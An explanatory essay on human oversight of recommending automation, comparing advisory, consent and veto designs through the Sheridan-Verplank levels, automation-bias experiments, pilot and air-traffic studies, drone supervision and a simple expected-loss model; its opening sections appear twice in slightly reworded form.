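# Automation that recommends and an operator who may accept or ignore it: designs, behaviour and failures

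## The basic designs and what happens when the operator does nothing

Many automated systems recommend an action but leave the final decision to a person. Pilots, air-defence crews, doctors and programmers all work with such systems. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this person the operator. The operator may accept, reject or ignore the recommendation.

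In an imaginary waterworks, a program monitors the pressure in the mains and proposes closing a valve when the pressure in one pipe climbs. Under an advisory design, the program only shows the advice on the control-room screen, and the operator has to close the valve by hand. Under a consent design, the program closes the valve once the operator presses a button on the screen. Under a veto design, the screen shows a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, after which the program closes the valve unless the operator has cancelled. Engineers also call the consent design "management by consent" and the veto design "management by exception".

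All three designs produce the same result when the operator reads the message and makes a decision. The valve closes if the operator agrees with the message and stays open if not. The designs differ when the operator does not respond, for example because of a phone call. The valve then stays open under the advisory and consent designs but closes under the veto design. This result is called the default outcome, and neither default is safe in itself. Leaving the valve open floods a street if the pipe is about to burst, while closing it needlessly cuts off the water to a district if the pressure sensor has failed.

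### The ten levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from undersea research. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, along with their sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were close to their depth limits, and no robot could yet do one-off jobs on the seabed without human help, so the practical question was how much of the work to give to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten options, ranging from none of it to all of it.

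Their original table was long, so most later writers use the condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed two decades later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The middle column below paraphrases that version. The right-hand column is an addition that follows from the wording.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
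|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | No action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows the person a restricted time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | The action goes ahead |
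| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

At level 4, the advisory design, the computer suggests an action but does not carry it out. Following the suggestion takes work, so the easiest course for a busy operator is to ignore it.

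At level 5 the computer makes the same single suggestion and can also carry it out, but only if the operator approves. If the operator does nothing, the valve stays open indefinitely. The table sets no time limit for approval at level 5, though in practice a suggestion can become outdated, for example if the pipe bursts before the operator approves closing the valve.

At level 6 the computer no longer needs anyone's approval and acts unless the operator stops it within a restricted time. The table does not specify how long that time is, so a system that waits four seconds and one that waits four hours both belong at level 6, although they are very different for the operator.

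The wording of these two lines matters, and some copies get it wrong. In one online summary of Parasuraman and colleagues, the computer acts at level 5 "if the human does not intervene" and at levels 6 and 7 unless the person responds in time. All three levels therefore describe a veto design, which leaves no level for a consent design, where the system waits for approval. An air-traffic-control article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary keeps the distinction. At level 5 the computer acts "when and if the human approves", and at level 6 the person has a restricted time to veto the action.

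The main objection to putting all these designs on one ladder comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. A single scale from full human control to full computer control implies that the person loses some control with every gain in automation. Shneiderman (2020) proposed separate scales for automation and human control, and urged designers to aim high on both. The book chapter *Introduction: Rising above the Levels of Automation* (2022) likewise objects that a zero-sum assumption has limited what designers imagine. At the waterworks, for example, two programs might both close valves after a countdown. One gives the operator ten minutes, a large cancel button and a way to reopen the valve afterwards. The other gives ten seconds and hides the cancel command in a menu. Both programs are at level 6 and do the same amount of work, but the operator has far more control with the first.

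A practitioner writing on the blog SmartData Collective makes a smaller complaint, that the ladder ties the number of alternatives shown to how much say the operator has, though the two vary independently. On the ladder, the system asks for approval, allows a veto or acts alone only once the alternatives have been narrowed to one. But plenty of business software shows several alternatives with one marked as the favourite, and it may ask for approval, wait for a veto or proceed on its own.

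Sheridan replies to critics of the levels in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. He writes that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. They never intended the list as guidance for design, he says, and a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. This seems a fair defence of the 1978 report but a weaker one of the later model, because Parasuraman and colleagues did offer theirs as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. Instead of choosing one level for the whole system, a designer using their model sets the level separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The waterworks program could read the sensors and interpret the pressure without human help and still need a person's approval to operate the valve.

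Even the four-part version may not predict what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by David Kaber, agreed with him that models based on stages of human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems faced by designers of real operating environments. Their objection is different in kind from Shneiderman's, and I think it is more damaging for anyone who wants to predict an operator's behaviour from a system's level of automation.

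## The basic designs and what happens when the operator does nothing

Many automated systems propose an action and let a person decide whether to accept, reject or ignore it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this person the operator. Pilots, air-defence crews, doctors and programmers all work with systems of this kind.

In an imaginary waterworks, a program monitors the pressure in the mains and proposes closing a valve when the pressure in one pipe climbs. Under an advisory design, the program only displays this advice on the control-room screen, and the operator has to close the valve by hand. Under a consent design, the screen also shows a button, and the program closes the valve only if the operator presses it. Under a veto design, the screen shows a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, and the program closes the valve at the end unless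 the operator has cancelled. Engineers also call the consent design "management by consent" and the veto design "management by exception".

Under all of these designs, the valve closes if the operator reads the message and agrees with it, and stays open if the operator disagrees. The designs differ in their default outcome, which is what happens when the operator does not respond, perhaps because they are on the phone. The valve stays open under the advisory and consent designs and closes under the veto design. Neither default is safe in itself, because an open valve floods a street if the pipe is about to burst, and a closed valve needlessly cuts off water to a district if the pressure sensor has failed.

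### The ten levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from work on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles remotely, along with the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were close to their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. Sheridan and Verplank therefore set out ten ways to divide the work between a person and a computer, from the computer doing none of it to the computer doing all of it.

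Their original table was long, so later writers mostly use a condensed one that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The middle column below paraphrases the condensed table, and the right-hand column adds what follows from its wording.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
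| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | No action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows the person a restricted time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | The action goes ahead |
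| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

Level 4 is the advisory design, in which the computer only suggests an action. Following the suggestion takes work, so the easiest course for a busy operator is to ignore it.

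At level 5 the computer makes the same single suggestion and can also carry it out, but only if the operator approves. If the operator does nothing, the valve stays open. The table sets no time limit for approval at level 5, though in practice approval can come too late to help, for example after the pipe has burst.

At level 6 the computer acts without approval unless the operator stops it within a restricted time. The table sets no length for this time, so a system that waits four seconds and one that waits four hours are both level 6.

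Some copies of the scale garble levels 5 and 6. In one online summary of Parasuraman and colleagues, the computer acts at level 5 "if the human does not intervene" and at levels 6 and 7 unless the person responds in time. All three levels therefore describe a veto, which leaves no level for a consent design, where the system waits for approval. An air-traffic-control article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary keeps the distinction, with execution "when and if the human approves" at level 5 and a restricted time for a veto at level 6.

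The main objection to putting all these designs on one ladder comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. A single scale from full human control to full computer control implies that any increase in automation reduces the person's control. Shneiderman (2020) proposed two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control, and urged designers to aim high on both. The book chapter *Introduction: Rising above the Levels of Automation* (2022) criticises the same zero-sum assumption and says it has limited what designers imagine. For example, one version of the waterworks program could give the operator ten minutes to cancel, a large cancel button and a way to reopen the valve afterwards, while another gives ten seconds and hides the cancel command in a menu. Both versions sit at level 6 and the computer does the same amount in each, but the operator has far more control in the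 first.

A practitioner writing on the blog SmartData Collective makes the smaller complaint that the ladder ties the number of alternatives to the operator's say over the action, though the two vary independently. On the ladder, a system asks permission or allows a veto only once a single alternative is left. But the writer often met systems that keep several alternatives open with one favourite among them, and such a system could also ask permission, wait for a veto or simply proceed.

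In his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies to critics of the levels. He writes that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, that they never intended the list as guidance for design, and that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. This seems a fair defence of the 1978 report but a weaker one of the later model, which Parasuraman and colleagues did offer as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. They also moved away from a single scale by having the designer set the level separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The waterworks program could read the sensors and interpret the pressure without human help and still need a person's approval to operate the valve.

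Even the four-part version may not predict what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a commentary by Kaber, agreed with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to study the problems that designers of real operating environments face, rather than constrained, artificial situations. This is probably a more damaging objection than Shneiderman's to predicting an operator's behaviour from a system's level of automation.

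### What to compare instead

The levels are still useful as names for what the computer may do. Comparing the operator's role in real systems requires more detail than a number from one to ten, starting with what happens when the operator does nothing. In the table, this default outcome changes between levels 5 and 6.

The response window is the time between the proposal and the moment when the default outcome takes effect. It has to be long enough for the operator to notice the message, understand it, check it and answer. According to *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, automation should be able to block a user's action with no means of override only if the user would not have enough time to decide.

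An override is any decision by the operator that departs from the system's proposal, and some overrides take more effort than others. Cancelling the valve closure might take one keystroke, or it might take a password, a written reason and a call to a supervisor. In the second case, an operator who doubts the sensor may decide that cancelling is not worth the effort. Overriding can also cause the operator trouble later, if managers question only the people who disagreed with the system.

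Finally, designs differ in what the operator can see. An operator with a separate pressure gauge can check the program's proposal, but one who sees only the words "close valve" can only trust or distrust it. Under the FAA standard, designers should keep users informed of an automated system's mode, intent, function and output. That is a minimum, since a system can display its intent clearly and still be wrong about the pressure.

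### Automation bias

People do not always look at the gauges available to them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of mistake that result from it. An error of omission happens when people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. An error of commission happens when people follow a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it.

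Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes one of the founding experiments. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target in a simple flight simulation. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map, which were on the same screen, were always right.

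Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65 per cent. Only one of them followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The students' beliefs about who was responsible seem to explain these numbers better than blind faith in the aid does. The more strongly a student felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, the more errors of both kinds that student made. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing afterwards that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was about 94 per cent.

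Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarised the published version of the experiment by saying that people without the aid outperformed people with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The summary is true of the six unannounced events but not of the whole session. Out of 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 and the students without it to 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, its users were ahead by about eleven. The lead of five over the whole session may understate how much the aid helped, because the reported averages only add up if the unaided group got full marks on the six wrong-instruction events, where it had no instruction to mislead it. The aid therefore helped on most events and hurt on a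 few. Whether it is worth using depends on how serious the mistakes are, since the student experiment counted every response equally, but in a cockpit one of those few events could matter far more than the rest.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka had some students work in pairs, instructed some to verify the aid's output, and showed some the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. None of this measurably reduced either kind of error. Students who were taught about automation bias, including both kinds of error, followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their errors of omission did not fall.

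That uneven result fits a warning from Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who reviewed this literature and argued that terms like "over-reliance" cover several different mechanisms. One operator may skip the gauge for lack of time, while another may read it and still trust the computer over it. A longer response window would help only the first operator.

In all of these sessions the students pressed the buttons themselves, so the aid was advisory and nothing happened unless they acted. The experiments measure how well people catch a bad instruction, but they cannot show what difference the default outcome makes.

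### An illustrative model of consent and veto

A small illustrative model, whose numbers describe no real system, can isolate that difference. Suppose a share *q* of the system's proposals is wrong. The operator considers a proposal and decides within the response window with probability *r*. In that case, the operator rejects a wrong proposal with probability *h* and a right one with probability *f*. A good operator has a high *h* and a low *f*.

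Under consent, a wrong action goes ahead only if the proposal is wrong and the operator answers in time but fails to reject it, which has probability *q*·*r*·(1−*h*). Under veto, a wrong proposal goes ahead unless the operator answers in time and rejects it, so the probability of a wrong action is *q*·(1−*r*·*h*).

Right actions can also be lost. Under consent, a right action is carried out only if the operator answers and approves it, so the share lost is (1−*q*)·(1−*r*·(1−*f*)). Under veto, a right action is lost only if the operator answers and mistakenly rejects it, so the share lost is (1−*q*)·*r*·*f*.

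If *q* = 0.02, *r* = 0.6, *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, then out of 1,000 proposals, 20 are wrong and 980 are right. The operator gets to 600 of them in time, 12 wrong and 588 right, and rejects 6 of the wrong ones and about 29 of the right ones. Consent and veto differ only in what happens to the 400 unanswered proposals, 8 wrong and 392 right. All of them go ahead under veto and none under consent.

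| Out of 1,000 proposals | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions carried out | 6 | 14 |
| Right actions lost | about 421 | about 29 |

The two columns differ only in what happens to unanswered recommendations. Consent prevents 8 wrong actions but also blocks 392 right ones. It does less total harm than veto if *q* times the harm of a wrong action exceeds (1−*q*) times the harm of losing a right one. With *q* at 0.02, a wrong action has to be more than 49 times as harmful as a lost one. If a lost action counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong one as 100, the total is about 1,021 under consent and 1,429 under veto. If a wrong one counts as only 20, the totals are about 541 and 309.

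The condition does not depend on *r*, *h* or *f*. Better training raises *h* and makes both designs safer by the same amount, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The response rate *r* determines how much the choice of design matters. If the operator answers every proposal, none are left unanswered and the two designs give the same result. The break-even ratio does depend on the system's accuracy. It falls from 49 to 9 if one proposal in ten is wrong, and rises to 999 if one in a thousand is wrong. A more accurate system therefore strengthens the case for a veto design, provided that its rare mistakes are no more harmful than before.

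Strictly, *q* is the share of wrong proposals among those the operator leaves unanswered. If operators deal first with the proposals that look suspicious, fewer of the unanswered ones will be wrong. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the break-even ratio rises to 99. A crisis can have the opposite effect by producing bad sensor readings while the operator is busy. If 10 per cent of the unanswered proposals are wrong, consent has the lower expected loss at any ratio above 9. An average error rate from quiet days could therefore point to the wrong design for a crisis.

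Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values in a similar way to decide whether a person or a machine should do a failure-detection task. Their method uses each candidate's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the harm from wrong decisions and benefit from right ones. They note that it can also compare modes of automation. In the model above, 1−*h* corresponds to a person's misses, *f* to false alarms and *q* to the prior probability. The model adds *r* to separate an operator who looked and judged badly from one who never looked. Both might count as misses when choosing between a person and a machine, but they need separating when choosing a default, because the default only takes effect when nobody has looked.

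In real use, it can be hard to tell whether an operator who does nothing has made a decision or is not paying attention. Under a veto design, an operator who has checked the proposal and agrees with it has no reason to press anything, so the log looks the same as it would if nobody were there. Under a consent design, an operator who does not respond may have considered the proposal and rejected it.

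The comparison also assumes that *r*, *h* and *f* stay the same when the design changes, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Under consent, nothing gets done until somebody answers, which should raise *r*. But this requirement also produces a great many requests, nearly all of them harmless, and operators may pay less attention to them over time, which is called approval fatigue. Alert fatigue, an older, related idea, is declining attention to warnings after many that did not matter. Either one would lower *h*. Under veto, an operator who expects the system to carry on regardless may stop looking, which would lower *r*.

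Changes of this sort can reverse the result. Suppose that under consent the operator of the earlier example now answers 95 per cent of proposals instead of 60, but clicks through them and catches only 10 per cent of the wrong ones instead of half. The consent design then lets through about 17 wrong actions per thousand proposals, compared with 14 for the veto design with the old values. Finding out whether real operators behave like this requires observing the same people under both designs.

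## Pilots, controllers and drone operators: experiments on consent and veto

### What airline pilots prefer

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about three ways of running cockpit automation: consent, veto and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts. The reason they gave most often was control.

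The pilots' preference shifted towards veto when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was not critical. This makes some sense under the earlier model of consent and veto. A busy pilot leaves more proposals unanswered, and under consent those proposals are not carried out. If the task is not critical, a wrong action also does little harm. But a pilot who has no time to press "accept" may have no time to press "cancel" either. Under veto, the automation then acts without anyone checking it, which may be fine for the cabin temperature but not for an altitude near mountains.

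Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them. Substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. A pilot might, for example, disconnect an autopilot by accident and still struggle to change the route in the same aircraft's flight computer. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a 1998 paper by Olson and Sarter in which more than 75 per cent of the override problems that pilots reported concerned reprogramming the automation, and the rest concerned taking manual control. Making the automation easier to switch off would therefore not help much with most of the reported problems.

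### Approving a clearance that contains a conflict

Consent protects a pilot only if the pilot can tell what the system is about to do. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, an airliner whose flight management computer stores the planned route, altitudes and speeds. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions or permissions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a different conflict, and the pilot could refuse the proposed action or step in.

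Some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself (goal conflicts), and others were in what the automation did with it (implementation conflicts). Olson and Sarter (1999) use these terms in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* and divide each type further. In the table below, the impossible descent and the deleted altitude limits come from Olson's work, and the other examples are invented.

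| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, inappropriate | The clearance clashes with a regulation or another limit on the flight | A speed above the legal limit for that altitude |
| Goal, impossible | The clearance does not fit the aircraft's current state | "Descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation, less than expected | The automation carries out only part of the clearance | It loads a new route without the altitude that came with it |
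| Implementation, more than expected | The automation also changes something else | It changes the runway and deletes the altitude limits |
| Implementation, other than expected | The automation does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | It reaches the right altitude by a much steeper descent |

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They missed implementation conflicts particularly often, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

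Suppose a pilot has programmed a descent that must cross a certain point at 10,000 feet, and the controller then moves the landing from the left runway to the parallel one on the right. When the pilot enters the new runway, the flight computer on the 757 and many other Boeing aircraft deletes the stored altitude limits, because a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent path. That assumption is wrong when the new runway is parallel to the old one. The controller still expects the aircraft to cross the point at 10,000 feet, but the computer no longer has that limit.

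Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the indications they expect to change instead of scanning all the instruments. This works fairly well if the system does too little, since a pilot who looks for the new runway will notice that it isn't there. If the system does too much, the pilot will find the right runway and have no reason to look for the extra change. The flight computer can also show only a small part of its data at a time, so the missing limits may be on a page that is not open.

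The pilot agreed only to a change of runway, but the system treated this as agreement to everything that its software attaches to such a change. A message such as "this will delete three altitude limits" might help, because it would give the pilot something to check. A second request to confirm the runway would not.

Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a flight-computer page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed it. Olson blames the page's cluttered layout, which was full of numbers that looked alike. The research also compared text and graphical clearance displays. Olson recommends graphics for checking a descent path, where the pilot has to combine several values, and colour, brightness or sound for drawing attention to changes.

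Automatic loading caused a different problem. Some pilots had a system that loaded clearances sent by data link, a digital message channel between the ground and the aircraft, directly into the flight computer and autopilot controls. These pilots were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, they were less sure of their current altitude, which delayed or misdirected their response. Some presumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to troubleshoot it. Entering an altitude by hand is tedious and invites typing mistakes, but it makes the pilot look at the number.

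In doctoral work, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) also found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation both contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who assumes that a controller's clearance is sound has less reason to question it. The effect of distrusting automation is odd, because distrust ought to make people check more. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the system also used it less and knew less about how it behaved, but that is a guess.

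Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were less likely than pilots with fewer or more hours to notice the data-link system behaving inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. This is plausible, but the experiment had only 30 pilots, so each band of flying hours must have contained few people.

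These pilots were at the controls and answering clearances, so their main difficulty in the earlier model was a low *h*, the chance of rejecting a wrong proposal. A veto design would not have raised *h*, because a pilot who cannot see that an altitude limit is being deleted has no reason to cancel the deletion. The experiment is good evidence that consent can fail, but it does not support veto as the better design.

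Automation may not always leave pilots less aware. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, also sent pilots unacceptable clearances and measured whether they noticed, to study how automatic programming of the flight computer and reading clearances back affected awareness. Olson cites related work by the same pair to suggest that automation may free pilots from the details of control and give them a better picture of the overall route. A pilot may then know more about the weather ahead but less about the current altitude.

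Time pressure also played a part in a real accident in 1995, when the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach that left them little time to prepare. They were supposed to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit the terrain. Olson points out that the computer had no way to flag an instruction to fly away from the landing airport. The pilots chose the wrong point themselves rather than simply approving a machine's bad idea, but they had the same problem of noticing that a plan they had accepted did not match their intention.

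### The controller who steps in only for exceptions

Veto is meant to spare people this constant approving. In the 1990s, planners proposed this approach for air traffic control and called it "free flight". Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong. The management idea behind this was much older. In 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended that managers receive short summaries with the exceptions already picked out, so that they could think about broader policy.

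In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods asked what such a controller would have to do. Their version of veto is looser than the countdown in the waterworks example. Pilots fly as they choose unless the controller takes authority back, but nobody presents the controller with one proposed action and one deadline, so the controller has to notice that there is something to stop.

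Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is a departure from normal in the process itself, while an exception is a judgement that the people or machines in charge are not handling a situation well or soon will not be. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but there may be no exception if both crews have seen each other and one is about to turn. A computer can measure the distance between the aircraft fairly easily, but judging whether the crews will cope is much harder for it.

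Nobody had built a free-flight system, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that could happen in one. For the study they report most fully, they brought together four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and monitors flights for an airline. The controllers had almost 14 years of experience on average. The group learned the proposed rules from mocked-up pages of future handbooks, then gathered around a drawing of a radar screen. They could mark proposed movements on it and had no hard time limit.

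In the incident, two streams of traffic crossed and one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reports and collision-avoidance equipment may also have been faulty. Just before the failure, the crew had reported starting a climb, so nobody knew how high the aircraft was. The participants disagreed about whether the crew would follow the flight plan to the airline's home base, which has maintenance facilities, or land at the nearest suitable airport. One suggested asking the airline whether engine data showed the aircraft climbing, and another objected that this would need too much coordination.

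The controllers then considered their options, starting with the most forceful. One wanted to take control of all incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. Others protested that this would suddenly make them responsible for a whole rush-hour wave, and one said, "It would be a mad scramble." Five miles might also be twice the spacing needed, which would waste airspace. Another proposal let the pilots keep their freedom but required them to announce every move in advance. A controller replied that a stream of announcements would distract controllers from the aircraft in trouble.

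Taking control of only the aircraft in front seemed more manageable, until somebody asked what the ones behind them would do. Controlling only some of the aircraft in the same airspace might even push them together. The controllers could still warn everyone, but they could not say where the silent aircraft was going, so the warning would be of little use. One then asked whether they had to do anything at all, and another observed that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays. By the end, the group had argued against doing the job that free flight was meant to leave to controllers.

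The participants had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much freedom to take from each, and they disagreed on all three. These decisions also depended on one another. Early on, nobody could tell which aircraft the problem would affect, so an intervention had to cover many of them. This made more work for the controllers and reduced traffic through the airspace, and pilots might resist because they saw no reason for the restriction. Later, fewer aircraft had to be included, but each needed detailed instructions quickly. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind, because intervening early is hard to justify and intervening late is hard to carry out.

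In an invented example, two aircraft are ten minutes from a dangerous conflict. A controller needs to watch for seven minutes to be confident that the pilots will not resolve it, and then needs four minutes to choose a solution and pass on instructions. A controller who waits to be confident therefore has only three minutes left, which is too few. Stepping in after three minutes would leave plenty of time, but the conflict might have resolved itself. Including more aircraft as a precaution would make the four minutes longer.

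Dekker and Woods accept that practice might help a little with the dilemma of when to intervene, but deny that it could remove it. Experience may even push controllers back and forth. After a late intervention they think "that was close" and start stepping in earlier. But an early intervention prevents the event that would have shown whether it was necessary, so controllers learn little from it and may drift back towards waiting, until the next close call.

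This argument is convincing about the direction of the problem but less convincing as evidence that the problem is fundamental. In the invented example, a display that cut the watching time from seven minutes to five would leave a minute to spare. Some incidents would still develop too fast, but a discussion around a still picture cannot show how many. The group found no plan it liked even with unlimited time, which strengthens the result. However, the participants never saw their plans tried out, and a plan that sounds like a mad scramble might have worked.

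Some support comes from outside the laboratory. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on automated steelmaking at the Dutch company Hoogovens, where supervisors could see little of what the automation was doing. They did not know whether manual action would interfere with an automatic correction already under way, so they often let problems grow.

An alarm that goes off at a fixed limit does not remove the dilemma, because somebody has to choose the limit. The alarm will sound before anyone can tell whether there is a real problem if the limit is too low, and the controller will have to take over in the middle of a problem if it is too high. Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can look into a difficulty before deciding whether to take over.

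A China Airlines Boeing 747 accident shows why an autopilot should display how hard it is working. The aircraft lost an engine off San Francisco at an altitude it could not maintain on three engines. As it slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, which the crew could not easily see. They could have intervened at any time, but by the time they switched the autopilot off, the aircraft was much harder to fly, and they were unprepared for the force they suddenly needed. It fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered. Olson uses the case to show that machines can fail abruptly, without the warning a struggling colleague would have given.

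### Supervising several drones

Neither the 757 experiment nor the free-flight study gave the same people the same task under both consent and veto. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) came closer in *Human interaction with levels of automation and decision-aid fidelity in the supervisory control of multiple simulated unmanned air vehicles*. Twelve participants operated one, two or four simulated drones to search for targets, under manual control, consent and veto. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the others, and the researchers did not tell them which to expect.

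Consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and veto. The effect of the design on participants' ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on the other conditions.

The earlier model does not readily predict an advantage for consent. When the advice is perfect, consent can only lose right actions, because there are no wrong ones to prevent. When 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, consent does less harm in the model only if a wrong action is more than 19 times as harmful as a lost right one. If consent does better on a task where wrong actions are less harmful than that, the design must have changed how people behaved, perhaps because having to approve each proposal kept them looking at the targets.

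In *Operator scheduling strategies in supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2007) found a similar weakness when one person supervised four simulated drones with increasing amounts of computer support. Operators with a veto design showed signs of automation bias. Greater involvement also caused problems, since operators who received explicit recommendations and could negotiate later arrival times at targets became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. When workload was low, operators' strategies worked fairly well at every level of automation.

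The number of vehicles matters because one operator has to check all their proposals. Suppose each drone produces a proposal about once a minute, at random times, and the operator needs 12 seconds to check one. If the operator checks them in order of arrival, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins as *s*·*u*/(2·(1−*u*)), where *s* is the checking time and *u* is the share of the operator's time spent checking.

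| Drones | Share of time spent checking | Average wait | Average time until answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent | 1.5 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| 2 | 40 per cent | 4 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 4 | 80 per cent | 24 seconds | 36 seconds |

A 30-second veto window would be comfortable for an operator with two drones. With four, the average proposal would need 36 seconds if all waited their turn, so many would go ahead before the operator had checked them. The operator would still be free one-fifth of the time on average, but proposals that arrive at random bunch together, and the free time comes when none are waiting. The figures are invented, but the sharp rise between two drones and four is not specific to them. A window tested with one vehicle can therefore be much too short for several, even if the software and the operator stay the same.

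If consent were required, the same queue would form, but the drone would wait for approval, perhaps circling or missing a target. The operator would at least know that it had not carried out the unchecked action.

### When there is no time for a veto

Designers cannot always make the veto window longer. The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki studied one such case in *Situation-adaptive autonomy for time-critical takeoff decisions* (2000), in which an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilot has to stop or continue, and the right choice depends on a speed called V1, calculated for each take-off from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. Below V1, the rule is to stop. At V1 or above, the rule is to continue into the air, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway.

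Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. If the failure warning comes at 120 knots, five seconds before V1, a system that announces "stopping in two seconds unless cancelled" would start braking at 128 knots, three seconds before V1. If the warning comes at 134 knots, only one and a half seconds remain. When the two-second window ends, the aircraft is at 142 knots and covering more than 70 metres of runway every second. Stopping was the right decision when the system proposed it, but it has become dangerous.

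The time left before the aircraft reaches V1 is (V1−*v*)/*a*, where *v* is its speed at the warning and *a* is its acceleration. The veto window plus the time needed to begin braking must fit within that time. Under a consent system, a pilot who hesitates for two seconds before approving also uses up some of it. If the pilot never answers, a consent system leaves the aircraft accelerating, while a badly timed veto system brakes too late.

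Removing the pilot from the decision would create other risks, because the warning might be false and an unnecessary stop at high speed is hazardous. Inagaki compared the options using probabilities and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have final authority. The pilot should have it well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

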